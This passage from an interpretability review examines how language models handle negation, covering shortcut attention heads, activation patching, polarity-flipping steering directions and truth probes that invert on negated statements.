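| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

The models aren't guessing on the negated prompts, even though they choose correctly between the two words only about 50% of the time. Llama-3.1 prefers the "frog" type of answer on 95.2% of the affirmative prompts. If "not" had no effect, the model would prefer the same word just as often on the negated prompts and would be right only about 5% of the time. Since it is right 50.5% of the time, the negation must reverse its preference on at least 45% of the prompts.

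Sensitivity measures whether the negation moves the logits in the right direction, even if the move is too small to change the answer. Write Δ for the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog". The model is sensitive on a pair if

Δ(negated prompt) > Δ(affirmative prompt).

For example, suppose Δ is −6 after "indeed an amphibian" and −1 after "not an amphibian". The model still answers "frog" to both, so it is wrong on the negated prompt. But "frog" drops from about 400 times as probable as "dog" to less than three times, so the pair counts as sensitive. The models pass this test on 95% to 98% of pairs.

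The test is easy to pass, because a shift of 0.01 counts as much as a shift of 5. The word "indeed" might also contribute by making "frog" more likely on the affirmative side. As a check, Zhou and colleagues replaced the two answers with arbitrary tokens 500 times, and the average shift was reliably larger for the real answers in every model (p < 0.002). When they repeated the evaluation with several acceptable answers per prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 53% and 64%, still far below the affirmative figures. The models evidently respond to "not", but something else often outweighs that response.

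### Copying "not" onto the negated phrase

A network could get from "not an amphibian" to "dog" in two ways. Under the suppression hypothesis, the word "animal" raises the logits of many animals, and the model then lowers the logits of the amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, the model first builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which might resemble "mammal", and that representation raises the logits of suitable animals. Earlier interpretability work found attention heads that lower the logits of the tokens they attend to, which favours suppression. Some neuroscience research favours construction.

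Under both hypotheses, the network must combine "not" with "amphibian", so Zhou and colleagues began at the last token of the negated phrase. At each layer, they collected the residual-stream vectors at that position for both versions of every prompt, reduced them to two dimensions, and fitted a linear classifier to separate the negated prompts from the affirmative ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was almost perfect on held-out prompts by layer 4. Attention in the early layers must therefore have copied information about "not" to "amphibian", because only attention can move information between tokens.

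However, the classifier may only detect that the preceding word was "not" instead of "indeed". Better evidence that models use such information comes from translation. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, took pairs such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They subtracted the average activation at the affirmative verb from the average at the negated verb to get a "not" direction. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this direction at one layer while the model read a new sentence to translate.

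In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction to affirmative English sentences produced a negated translation in 94.9% of cases, and subtracting it from negated ones removed the negation in 91.0%. To count as a success, the translation also had to keep the rest of the content. A typical random direction never worked. A direction from English sentences also flipped the polarity of French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences in all six models tested, with varying success rates. In the smaller Gemma-3-4B, a single sparse-autoencoder feature at layer 4 was enough for success rates of at least 91% in all four languages. This feature is most active at negation words.

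The direction represents more than the word "not". In 44 cases the models had translated a negated Chinese sentence into one with no explicit negation, such as "We are unwilling to participate". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases, changing this example to "We want to participate". The models preserved polarity almost perfectly when they translated without intervention. Translating "not" therefore seems much easier for a model than finding a word that fits after it, perhaps because the source sentence already supplies the content.

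### From "amphibian" to the last position

Attention then has to move the information once more, to the last position of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues located this step with two interventions. In the first, a form of activation patching, they ran the negated prompt but replaced the attention output at the last position with the output from the affirmative prompt, a few layers at a time. They counted how often the preference flipped from "dog" to "frog". The second was the ablation described earlier, which stops attention from moving information from "amphibian".

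Both interventions suggest that the models process negation in their middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, ablating attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Results for Mistral-7B were similar. Ablation is the cleaner test because patching both removes the negated signal and inserts an affirmative one, and either change could flip the answer.

Yoon and colleagues found a similar indirect route in Gemma-3-12B, which they tested on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They swapped the information that attention carries between groups of tokens and measured how far the balance between the two answers moved back towards its value without the negation. Swapping the information passed from "not" to category words such as "the capital of" moved it by 15%, with the largest effect in layers 8 to 11. Swapping the information passed from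 the category words to the last position moved it by 22%, in layers 22 to 25. Swapping along the direct path from "not" to the last position moved it by only 1.3%.

They also subtracted the average change that negation causes at the last position. At layer 24 of Gemma-3-12B, this restored the original answer in 42% of the negated questions, compared with 5% without the intervention. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the intervention had its largest effect at layer 13, counting from zero, which agrees well with Zhou and colleagues' result for the base model. The effect was weaker in Llama than in Gemma, and the intervention had no effect at Llama's layer 24.

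### Does the model construct an opposite?

Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 to see what these middle layers write at the last position. When the prompt contained "not gases", the attention output raised the logit of "solid". "Not in Asia" raised "America", and "not located near the ocean" raised "inland". The researchers used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to check the ten most promoted tokens at each layer for words related to the negated phrase. It found at least one in over 80% of the examples. It also found words related to the original concept among the most suppressed tokens in over 30% of the examples, such as "Europeans" when the prompt excluded Europe. Both rates peaked at layer 14, where the ablation did the most damage.

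The last step takes place in the MLPs of roughly layers 17 to 25. Zhou and colleagues measured how much each component added to the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog". They compared this amount between the negated and affirmative prompts, and made a second comparison with a run in which they had ablated attention. Late MLPs scored highly in both comparisons. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find individual features that promote suitable answers. For example, after "Here is a list of operating systems that are not open source:", a feature at layer 21 promotes "Windows" and ".exe". They found interpretable features of this kind for 8 of the about 20 prompts they examined by hand, so the evidence for this step is weaker than for the earlier ones.

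Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both construction and suppression, with construction playing the larger part. The evidence that construction occurs is reasonably good, but the comparison of 80% with 30% is a weak basis for ranking the two. The annotator saw ten tokens at each of nine layers, so it had 90 chances to find a match, and its instructions listed "Remaining" as an acceptable match for "not biodegradable". The two figures are also counts of examples, so they don't measure how much each process changes the answer. A promoted word like "mammal" need not come from "not an amphibian" either, since the prompt also contains "animal", and mammals are the animals people write about most. Running the same count on affirmative prompts would show how often these words appear without negation.

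Yoon and colleagues offer evidence that the alternative a model gives is often a default. In Gemma-3-12B, they found heads that normally attend to words like "Spain" and support the answer "Madrid". Negation reduces this attention, while other heads attend more to words like "the capital of", which keeps the answer in the right category. Some MLP neurons then promote particular candidates, such as "Paris", and tend to promote similar candidates within a category whatever the original answer was. On this account, the model weakens its support for Madrid and falls back on a default city, rather than working out which answers remain once Madrid is excluded. Consistent with this, they also found that models repeat the original answer more often when it is their most common answer to negated questions in that category.

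They also measured the size of each effect. Resetting 256 of the neurons to their values without the negation raised the log-probability of the original answer by 4.05 and lowered that of the alternative by 2.47, so under negation these neurons suppress the original answer more than they promote the alternative.

The two studies may disagree partly because their prompts differ. "Not a gas" has a fairly definite opposite for the model to construct, whereas "not the capital of Spain" excludes one city and leaves thousands, so the model can construct little beyond "some other city".

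Suppression is also incomplete. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares prompts that simply mention a concept, prompts that tell the model to suppress it, and prompts that leave it out. The concept was easiest to recover from the model's internal states when it was simply mentioned, somewhat harder when the model was told to suppress it, and far harder when it was left out.

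### Attention that favours the affirmative completion

If the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B process "not" correctly, later layers must often reverse the effect. Zhou and colleagues found that ablation at layer 14 lowered accuracy on negated prompts, while ablation around layer 17 raised it. They infer that attention heads around layer 17, which they call shortcut heads, promote words that commonly occur with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of "not".

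They then tested how much of the error this explains by ablating attention in every layer from a chosen layer through the last. They left the MLPs and the information already present at each position intact. The table gives the best result for each model.

| Model | Negated prompts, intact model | Negated prompts, late attention ablated | Ablated from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
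| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

All six models improved, by 8 to 21 percentage points, and the best starting layer was always in the second half of the network. By that layer, accuracy on affirmative prompts had almost reached its normal level, and later attention helped only with affirmative prompts. Applying the logit lens to a middle layer, which skips the later layers, also raised accuracy on negated prompts, but only to between 54% and 62%.

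The reported gains are probably somewhat too large, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts they report results on. The ablation disables all the heads in a layer together, so it identifies a range of layers but not particular heads. About a third of the answers were still wrong after the ablation, so there may be other causes.

One such cause is that the correction is too weak. Yoon and colleagues measured how much attention one important head in Gemma-3-12B gave to words like "Spain". Negation reduced that share from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated its answer. When the researchers doubled the changes that negation causes in the 256 neurons, the model repeated its original answer on only 59% of the questions it had previously failed. Blocking five heads from attending to words like "Spain" still left the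 rate at 95%.

These accounts overlap, since a head that keeps retrieving "Madrid" despite the negation could count as a shortcut or as retrieval that the model has failed to suppress. But removing five such heads had only a small effect, so it is unlikely that a few of them cause most of the errors, at least in Gemma. Yoon and colleagues also found no sign in any of four models that these heads supported the original answer more strongly in the questions that later failed.

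Studies of instructions like "Do not say Paris" also attribute failures to different components. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), when the model disobeyed, late MLPs promoted the forbidden word more strongly and late attention suppressed it less than usual. Late attention therefore helped the model obey, the opposite of its role in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. In just over a quarter of the failures, naming the forbidden word had made it more probable. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) disabled attention heads one at a time and found that 26.7% of them contributed to such a rebound, while 29.7% contributed to suppression. The outcome probably depends on a balance between these heads that shifts with the task, and no single layer is likely to be responsible in every case.

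### When the shortcut appears in training

Zhou and colleagues looked for the origin of the shortcut in released checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-2's pre-training. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training, then rose again and levelled off. The model was already sensitive to negation early on.

A model guessing at random would have stayed near 50%, so the drop indicates a systematic preference for the affirmative completion. This preference makes sense if the model learns that "frog" goes with "amphibian" before it learns how "not" changes a sentence's meaning. Kassner and Schütze suspected something similar of BERT, because negated sentences are much rarer than affirmative ones in training text, and the closest match to a negated sentence is often an affirmative one.

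The checkpoints show when the behaviour appeared more reliably than they show when particular heads began to cause it. Early word association could be spread over many components, and the attention that causes errors in the finished model might have started doing so later. Ablating late-layer attention at each checkpoint would show when it began to lower accuracy. Because the preference appears during pre-training, it can't be the result of later training to be agreeable or helpful.

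### Layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, also locate negation in the middle of a network, this time the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates, such as capitals, jobs and abilities. For each pair they compared the probability of the same target word t after the affirmative beginning a and the negated beginning n:

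NES = log P(t | a) − log P(t | n).

This measure is called the Negation Effect Score, and a positive value counts as a failure. GPT-2 fails on every sentence about capitals, with an average score of 2.04.

That reading is questionable because a positive score means that the negation made the target less likely. If the target is the true completion, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is", a model that processes "not" correctly should get a positive score. A score of 2.04 would mean that "not" makes "Paris" about 7.7 times less probable, and the 100% failure rate would be a 100% success rate. A positive score is a failure only if the target fits the negated sentence better than the original.

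The same problem affects the search for the heads responsible. Al Mofael and colleagues copied activations from the affirmative run into the negated run, first for whole layers and then for single heads. The largest effects were in layers 4 to 6, particularly in one head in layer 4 and one in layer 5. Copying these heads' outputs raised the score. The patch changes only the negated run, so by the formula a higher score means the target became even less likely after the negation. If these heads carried the effect of "not", replacing their outputs with affirmative ones should have made the target more likely and brought the score closer to zero.

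Disabling the most influential heads also raised the score on the sentences about abilities. In the negated run, then, these heads were supporting the target and counteracting the negation, so they look more like the shortcut than like a circuit that processes "not". Al Mofael and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the heads may encode a preference for affirmative statements, but elsewhere they describe the heads as implementing negation.

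On xNot360, a public set of 360 sentence pairs, the effects nearly vanished. Disabling the heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, and inserting their affirmative activations changed it to 0.764. Disabling random heads had no clear effect, but the 0.007 drop from disabling the selected heads changes the ratio of the two probabilities by less than 1%, and the score moved in the opposite direction on the ability sentences. The depth matches that in the larger models, since layer 5 of 12 is about as far into the network as layer 14 of 32. The study is therefore some evidence that attention in the middle layers affects how GPT-2 responds to "not", but it doesn't show which heads carry out the negation.

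### Why "frog" does not mean "Yes"

In these experiments, models prefer the affirmative completion of a sentence because it is associated with words in the prompt. The shortcut promotes "frog", for example, because the prompt contains "amphibian". "Yes" and "No" have no such association with amphibians, and the instruction "Answer Yes or No" offers both on every prompt. The preference for affirmative completions may therefore be unrelated to any preference for "Yes", so these experiments don't establish that transformers have a built-in lean towards affirmative answers.

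A similar failure in a yes/no question would produce a different error. A model that answers "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" as if the last word were "correct" will say "Yes" to right answers and "No" to wrong ones. In the four-term formula from the worked example, this is w, the judgment that ignores the question's negation. It can be large even when b, the lean towards the word "Yes", is zero. The two are easy to confuse unless the test set has equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

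A direct test would ablate the same late attention in the same base models while they answer a balanced set of yes/no questions. If the shortcut is only word association, b should not change. A change in b would suggest that the shortcut and the answer-polarity prior share some components.

Association could also work in the other direction, with "not" making "No" or "False" more likely wherever it appears. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, because its models answer with a verdict. Each prompt gives an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model replies T if the claim must be true, F if it must be false and U if the assumption doesn't settle it. The right answer depends on whether the two sentences have the same polarity, so it should be T when both are negated.

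Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, the two models the researchers studied in detail, preferred T when both sentences were negated, which a simple link between "not" and "False" can't explain. Another test used three assumptions, only one of which described the event in the claim. Adding or removing "did not" in the relevant assumption changed Qwen's logit difference between T and F by 14.29 on average, compared with 0.39 for the same edit in an irrelevant assumption. The word "not" must therefore have little general effect on which answer this model prefers. However, Doan and colleagues chose models that could do the task, and four of the seven they tried were right less than 60% of the time when the assumption and the claim described different events.

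They also traced how the information changes on its way to the answer. For each variable, they searched for a 64-dimensional part of the residual stream that they could copy from one prompt to another, changing the answer as if only that variable had changed. In Qwen, this worked for the claim's own polarity in 88% of cases at the end of the claim, on the hardest of several controls, but in only 13% at the position where the model gives its answer. For the relation between the two polarities, same or different, it worked in over 99% of cases at both positions. In Phi-4 Mini, the success rate for the claim's polarity fell less, from 77% to 52%.

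So by the time Qwen answers, it has largely replaced its representation of the negation with a representation of whether the two sentences agree. The part of the residual stream that represents agreement also kept working when the researchers replaced "did not" with "failed to", which contains no negation word. Doan and colleagues can't distinguish this representation from a general decision between true and false, so it may already be the model's verdict. The finding doesn't show whether a model represents the truth of a single negated statement in the same way, or how it handles a question that asks for the opposite property.

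Like other patching experiments, these can't detect a constant preference for one answer word. They show that "not" can affect the model's verdict without favouring one answer word over another. It remains unclear whether the model adds such a preference when it turns the verdict into a word.

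## Separating truth from sentence polarity in hidden states

A probe that separates true statements from false ones can get the answers backwards when the statements contain "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, using a type of probe that Azaria and Mitchell had designed to read truth from a model's hidden states. Each probe is a small neural network that reads the vector at a statement's last word. Levinstein and Herrmann fed LLaMA-30B thousands of statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", trained the probes on several topics and tested them on a topic left out of training. The probes classified 69% to 97% of these new statements correctly.

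They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Topic | Layer (of 60) | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after training on some negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| Scientific facts | 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Scientific facts | 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
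| Companies | 52 | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |
| Companies | 56 | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Companies | 60 | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

Five of the six probes did worse than guessing on negated statements. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training set, along with negated statements about the other topic. The retrained probes still did poorly, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements but not in general. The retraining was a weak remedy, though, because the added negations made up only about 3% of the training statements for the tests on scientific facts.

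One such feature is how probable the text is. "The city of Paris is in France" is true and likely, but after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability. It was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. The corresponding correlations for statements about Spanish words were 0.95 and −0.89. A probe that detected likely text would therefore seem to detect truth if it were tested only on affirmative statements.

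### Three directions that are easy to confuse

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the failure with two truth signals. They model the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and polarity. The general truth direction t_G separates true statements from false ones in the same way whether or not they are negated. The polarity-dependent truth direction t_P also separates them, but negation swaps the sides on which true and false statements fall.

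| Statement | τ | p | τ·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Sydney is not the capital of Australia. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the statement mentions Canberra. In simple statements like these, t_P therefore tracks whether the city matches the description, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark had already proposed such a feature, which they called "close association". Text probability follows much the same pattern, so these datasets can't show whether t_P represents close association or text probability.

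Information about whether a sentence is negated varies with p alone. In the formula it is part of μ, because affirmative and negated statements have different averages, and neither direction encodes it. Several papers call t_P "the polarity direction", which makes it easy to mistake t_P for a direction that encodes negation.

Causal experiments also have to separate truth from polarity. In one control for their study of assumptions and claims, Doan and colleagues tried to change a sentence's polarity by copying activations from a run in which both sentences had the opposite polarity. The relation between the sentences was the same in both runs, so the copied activations should change the answer only if they represent polarity itself.

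### Why the probe inverts

Let t_A be half the difference between the average activations of true and false affirmative statements, and let t_N be the same quantity for negated statements. The formula gives

t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P.

A simple linear probe trained on affirmative statements uses t_A as its direction. After subtracting the mean, its score for an affirmative statement is τ·|t_G + t_P|², which always has the right sign. For a negated statement the score is

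(t_G + t_P) · τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The cross terms cancel, so this holds even if t_G and t_P aren't perpendicular. If t_P is longer than t_G, the bracket is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true negated ones. For example, if t_G and t_P are perpendicular with lengths 1 and 1.5, true affirmative statements score 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 and false ones score −3.25. True negated statements score 1 − 2.25 = −1.25 and false ones score 1.25.

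Measurements on a small model come close to this example. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted t_A on affirmative statements at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. t_A scored an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, while t_G scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. If t_A and t_N have equal length, t_P is about 1.56 times as long as t_G.

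When there is little noise, AUROC can fall almost to 0 even if t_P is only slightly longer, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the statements. Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold. If "not" shifts the average activation far enough, every negated statement falls on the same side of the threshold and accuracy is about 50%. This may be one reason the probes on LLaMA-30B did poorly on negations without reversing completely.

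The derivation also makes a failed probe weaker evidence that the model lacks a truth signal. In affirmative statements τ and τ·p are always equal, so a probe trained only on them can't separate t_G from t_P. Asking only "Is it correct?" creates the same confound, because the judgment and the answer word always agree. Adding negated statements to the training data removes the confound. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on equal numbers of city statements and their negations, the probes generalised better, mostly because they improved on negated statements about Spanish words.

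### Fitting a probe that handles negation

Bürger and colleagues turned their model into a classifier called TTPD, short for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, set out the algorithm when they compare it with other probes. It works roughly as follows:

1. Record the activation at the last token of labelled true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, and subtract the mean.
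2. Find the truth directions by least squares, which chooses the vectors that best predict the activations from the labels.
3. Train a logistic regression to predict whether each statement is negated. Its weights give a separate polarity direction.
4. Project each activation onto t_G and onto that polarity direction.
5. Train a second logistic regression to predict truth from these two numbers.

The polarity direction in steps 3 to 5 is the one that varies with p alone. TTPD estimates t_P to keep it from contaminating t_G, then leaves t_P out of the classification. Including a polarity score lets the classifier use a different threshold on t_G for negated statements, which helps if "not" shifts their average along t_G.

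Bürger and colleagues report 94% accuracy on simple statements, and found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. The general direction, t_G, seems to work in a larger model too. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that t_G, fitted to four sets of 354 statements at layer 49 of Qwen3-32B, ranked true statements above false ones perfectly within each polarity. On 200 other statements, its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 in fifteen fine-tuned models. The perfect ranking on the fitted topics overstates its usefulness as a detector, because at a threshold that let through 1% of false statements, only half of the true ones passed in the median model.

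### A stable subspace or a passing stage?

Bürger and colleagues analysed each model at the single layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained a separate linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each probe took as input the activation at the final full stop of statements like "The city of Paris is in France."

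From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, they began to rank negated statements correctly.

Poulis and colleagues compared the fraction of truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was shrinking. They infer that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

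They also describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, which is slightly misleading. A probe that only detected "not" would give all negated statements about the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates true negated statements from false ones very well but ranks them in the wrong order. So the model already has information by layer 4 about whether Paris and France belong together.

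This order makes sense as a computation because the truth of a negated statement is the product of τ·p and p. A network could first work out whether the city and country match, then combine the result with the negation. The order also fits evidence that, in the base version of this model, attention around layer 14 carries processed negation to the last position. But Poulis and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so they haven't shown that the model computes t_G from t_P.

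Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they were the same. In the formula, t_A and t_N are opposite if only t_P is present, perpendicular if t_P and t_G have equal length, and identical if only t_G remains. Results from two models of different generations therefore support the idea of a passing stage.

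The timing of this transition varies between models, though, and some may never complete it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, t_P is still dominant at layer 14 of 28, whereas t_G is already dominant at the same relative depth in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. LLaMA-30B is harder to explain this way, because the probes failed in its last nine layers, where t_G should long since have been dominant.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on differences between models. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations.

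| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues argue that Levinstein and Herrmann mistook an inconsistency in the model for a fault in the probes. The type of probe made little difference in the stronger models. Probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights reached an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the probes weren't creating the truth signal.

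However, they count any AUROC above 0.5 as a successful transfer, and they tested each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched. Success on four of six topics is roughly what one would expect there, since a small difference between topics could decide whether transfer succeeds. Some of the apparent difference in capability may therefore reflect how far each model's processing has progressed by the chosen layer. Testing every layer of Llama-2-7B would show whether the reversal disappears at any of them.

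### Asking for an assessment

In most of these experiments, the model only reads a statement. A model answering a yes/no question also has to prepare a reply, and this changes the direction that a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with prompts that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For facts about cities, probes trained on the two kinds of prompt were almost perpendicular. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements did much worse on the question prompts.

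Their controls suggest that the cue to answer affects this geometry more than the question does. Removing "Answer:" but keeping the question left the probe direction close to the one for bare statements. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. Prompts that began with "Read the following sentence." or the nonsense "Green table running bright." and ended in "Answer:" also moved the direction, though less than a request for an assessment did.

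Asking the model to assess a statement has another effect that the controls don't reproduce. Probes trained on equations with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the model just read the statements. Most prompts that asked for an assessment raised the average AUROC to 0.96. Such prompts may lead the model to represent correctness more uniformly across tasks. In the Gemma models, the improvement was larger for a different set of tasks, so which tasks benefit most depends on the model.

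A more uniform direction could also represent the upcoming reply. Prompts that asked for "True" or "False" gave nearly the same probe direction as prompts with a yes/no question, so the direction is unlikely to represent one specific word. But none of the prompts asked whether the statement was incorrect, so the direction could still represent an affirmative reply rather than the model's judgment of whether the statement is true.

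Adding context without requesting an answer has a milder effect. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions with and without added context in four models. The directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers but converged in the middle ones, and context generally increased the separation between true and false statements.

### From a truth direction to "TRUE" or "Yes"

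A direction can classify statements without affecting the model's output, so Marks and Tegmark tested whether theirs affected it. They gave LLaMA-2 two labelled examples and a third statement followed by "This statement is:". They then added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third statement. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

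In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference between the average activations of true and false city statements scored 0.77. Adding negated city statements to the training data, which largely removes t_P from the direction, raised the score to 0.85. In the 70B model, the same addition raised it from 0.58 to 0.81. The general direction therefore seems sufficient to change the verdict. The type of probe mattered a lot in the 13B model, where a direction from logistic regression on the same mixed data scored only 0.33, although it classified the test statements about as well.

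All the statements in this test were affirmative, and "TRUE" always meant true, so the result can't show whether the intervention changes the model's judgment or something closer to its choice of word. It is also a little awkward that a direction trained only on likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, even though it classified many of the datasets poorly.

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for more than one direction with this kind of effect. They searched for a truth cone, which is a set of perpendicular vectors and all their combinations with non-negative weights. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No" according to whether a statement was accurate. Training rewarded vectors that made the model answer "Yes" to false statements when added and "No" to true statements when removed, and that left its answers to unrelated instructions unchanged.

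The interventions worked best about 60% to 75% of the way through the network. Yu and colleagues sampled directions from each cone and counted how often removing one made a correct answer wrong. This happened every time for Qwen2.5-7B, even with a five-dimensional cone, and 97.3% of the time for Gemma-2-9B. But in Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% with one dimension to 27.1% with five.

If this is right, no single vector contains everything the model uses to give a truthful answer. But the number of dimensions is hard to interpret as a number of truth signals. Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.45 with the same direction, so adding any of them could work through that one direction. Removing one of them would remove only a fifth of a signal along that direction, so the removal results are better evidence for several dimensions than the addition results.

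The design also doesn't separate the answer word from truth, because "Yes" always means that the statement is accurate. A vector that only favours "Yes" could produce the same flips, so some dimensions of a truth cone may reflect an answer-polarity prior.

Extra dimensions may also come from mixing different kinds of facts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini compared a single direction with a linear probe that could use the whole activation. On simple facts the model knew, the direction scored an AUROC of 0.938 and the full probe 0.989. On a mixture of two more varied datasets, the figures were 0.638 and 0.841. All of these statements were affirmative, so t_P can't account for the larger gap on the mixture.

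### Statements that are neither true nor false

The formula with τ = ±1 has no value for a statement the model knows nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticize the assumption that a lack of support for a statement amounts to support for its negation. Their datasets include sentences about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in affirmative and negated forms. A model has no grounds for accepting either form, so inserting "not" shouldn't turn a false statement into a true one.

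They criticise two other common assumptions, that a benchmark's labels match the model's knowledge and that the information about truth is always at the last token. Their method, sAwMIL, examines every token of a statement and selects those most useful for classification. It trains separate linear probes for true, false and neither, then combines their scores into three probabilities. A calibration step turns these into a set of possible labels, which contains more than one label when the prediction is uncertain.

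Tests on sixteen models showed that they don't represent true and false symmetrically, and that they have a separate signal for "neither". Common probes didn't find a direction that was reliable and transferred between settings, and they sometimes did worse than asking the model directly. The asymmetry limits the two-direction formula, which treats a false statement as exactly a true one with the sign reversed. It doesn't undermine the explanation of the inversion, which needs only the difference between the averages for true and false statements.

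Questions about invented cities may give a misleading measure of a model's default answer, even though the model has no relevant knowledge to outweigh that default. As with "N/A", "No" is a reasonable reply, and the signal for "neither" may itself favour "No". A lean measured this way could be a response to unfamiliar names that has little effect on ordinary questions.

### The average that truth probes subtract

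The two-direction formula is closely related to the four terms of the logit difference in the worked example, Δ = b + u·q + w·t + c·t·q. The proposition in "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" is that the answer is incorrect. Its polarity p is the question polarity q, and its truth τ is t·q, where t is the judgment of the proposed answer. The product τ·p is therefore t.

Now suppose that the formula describes the model's final state at the position where it answers. Write the average as μ = m₀ + q·m₁, so that m₀ is the same for every question and m₁ changes sign when the question asks for the opposite property. Let d be the Yes-minus-No direction of the output projection. Then

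Δ = d·m₀ + q(d·m₁) + t(d·t_P) + t·q(d·t_G).

Comparing the terms gives b = d·m₀, u = d·m₁, w = d·t_P and c = d·t_G. So the judgment that ignores the question's negation affects the answer through t_P, and the correctly mapped judgment affects it through t_G.

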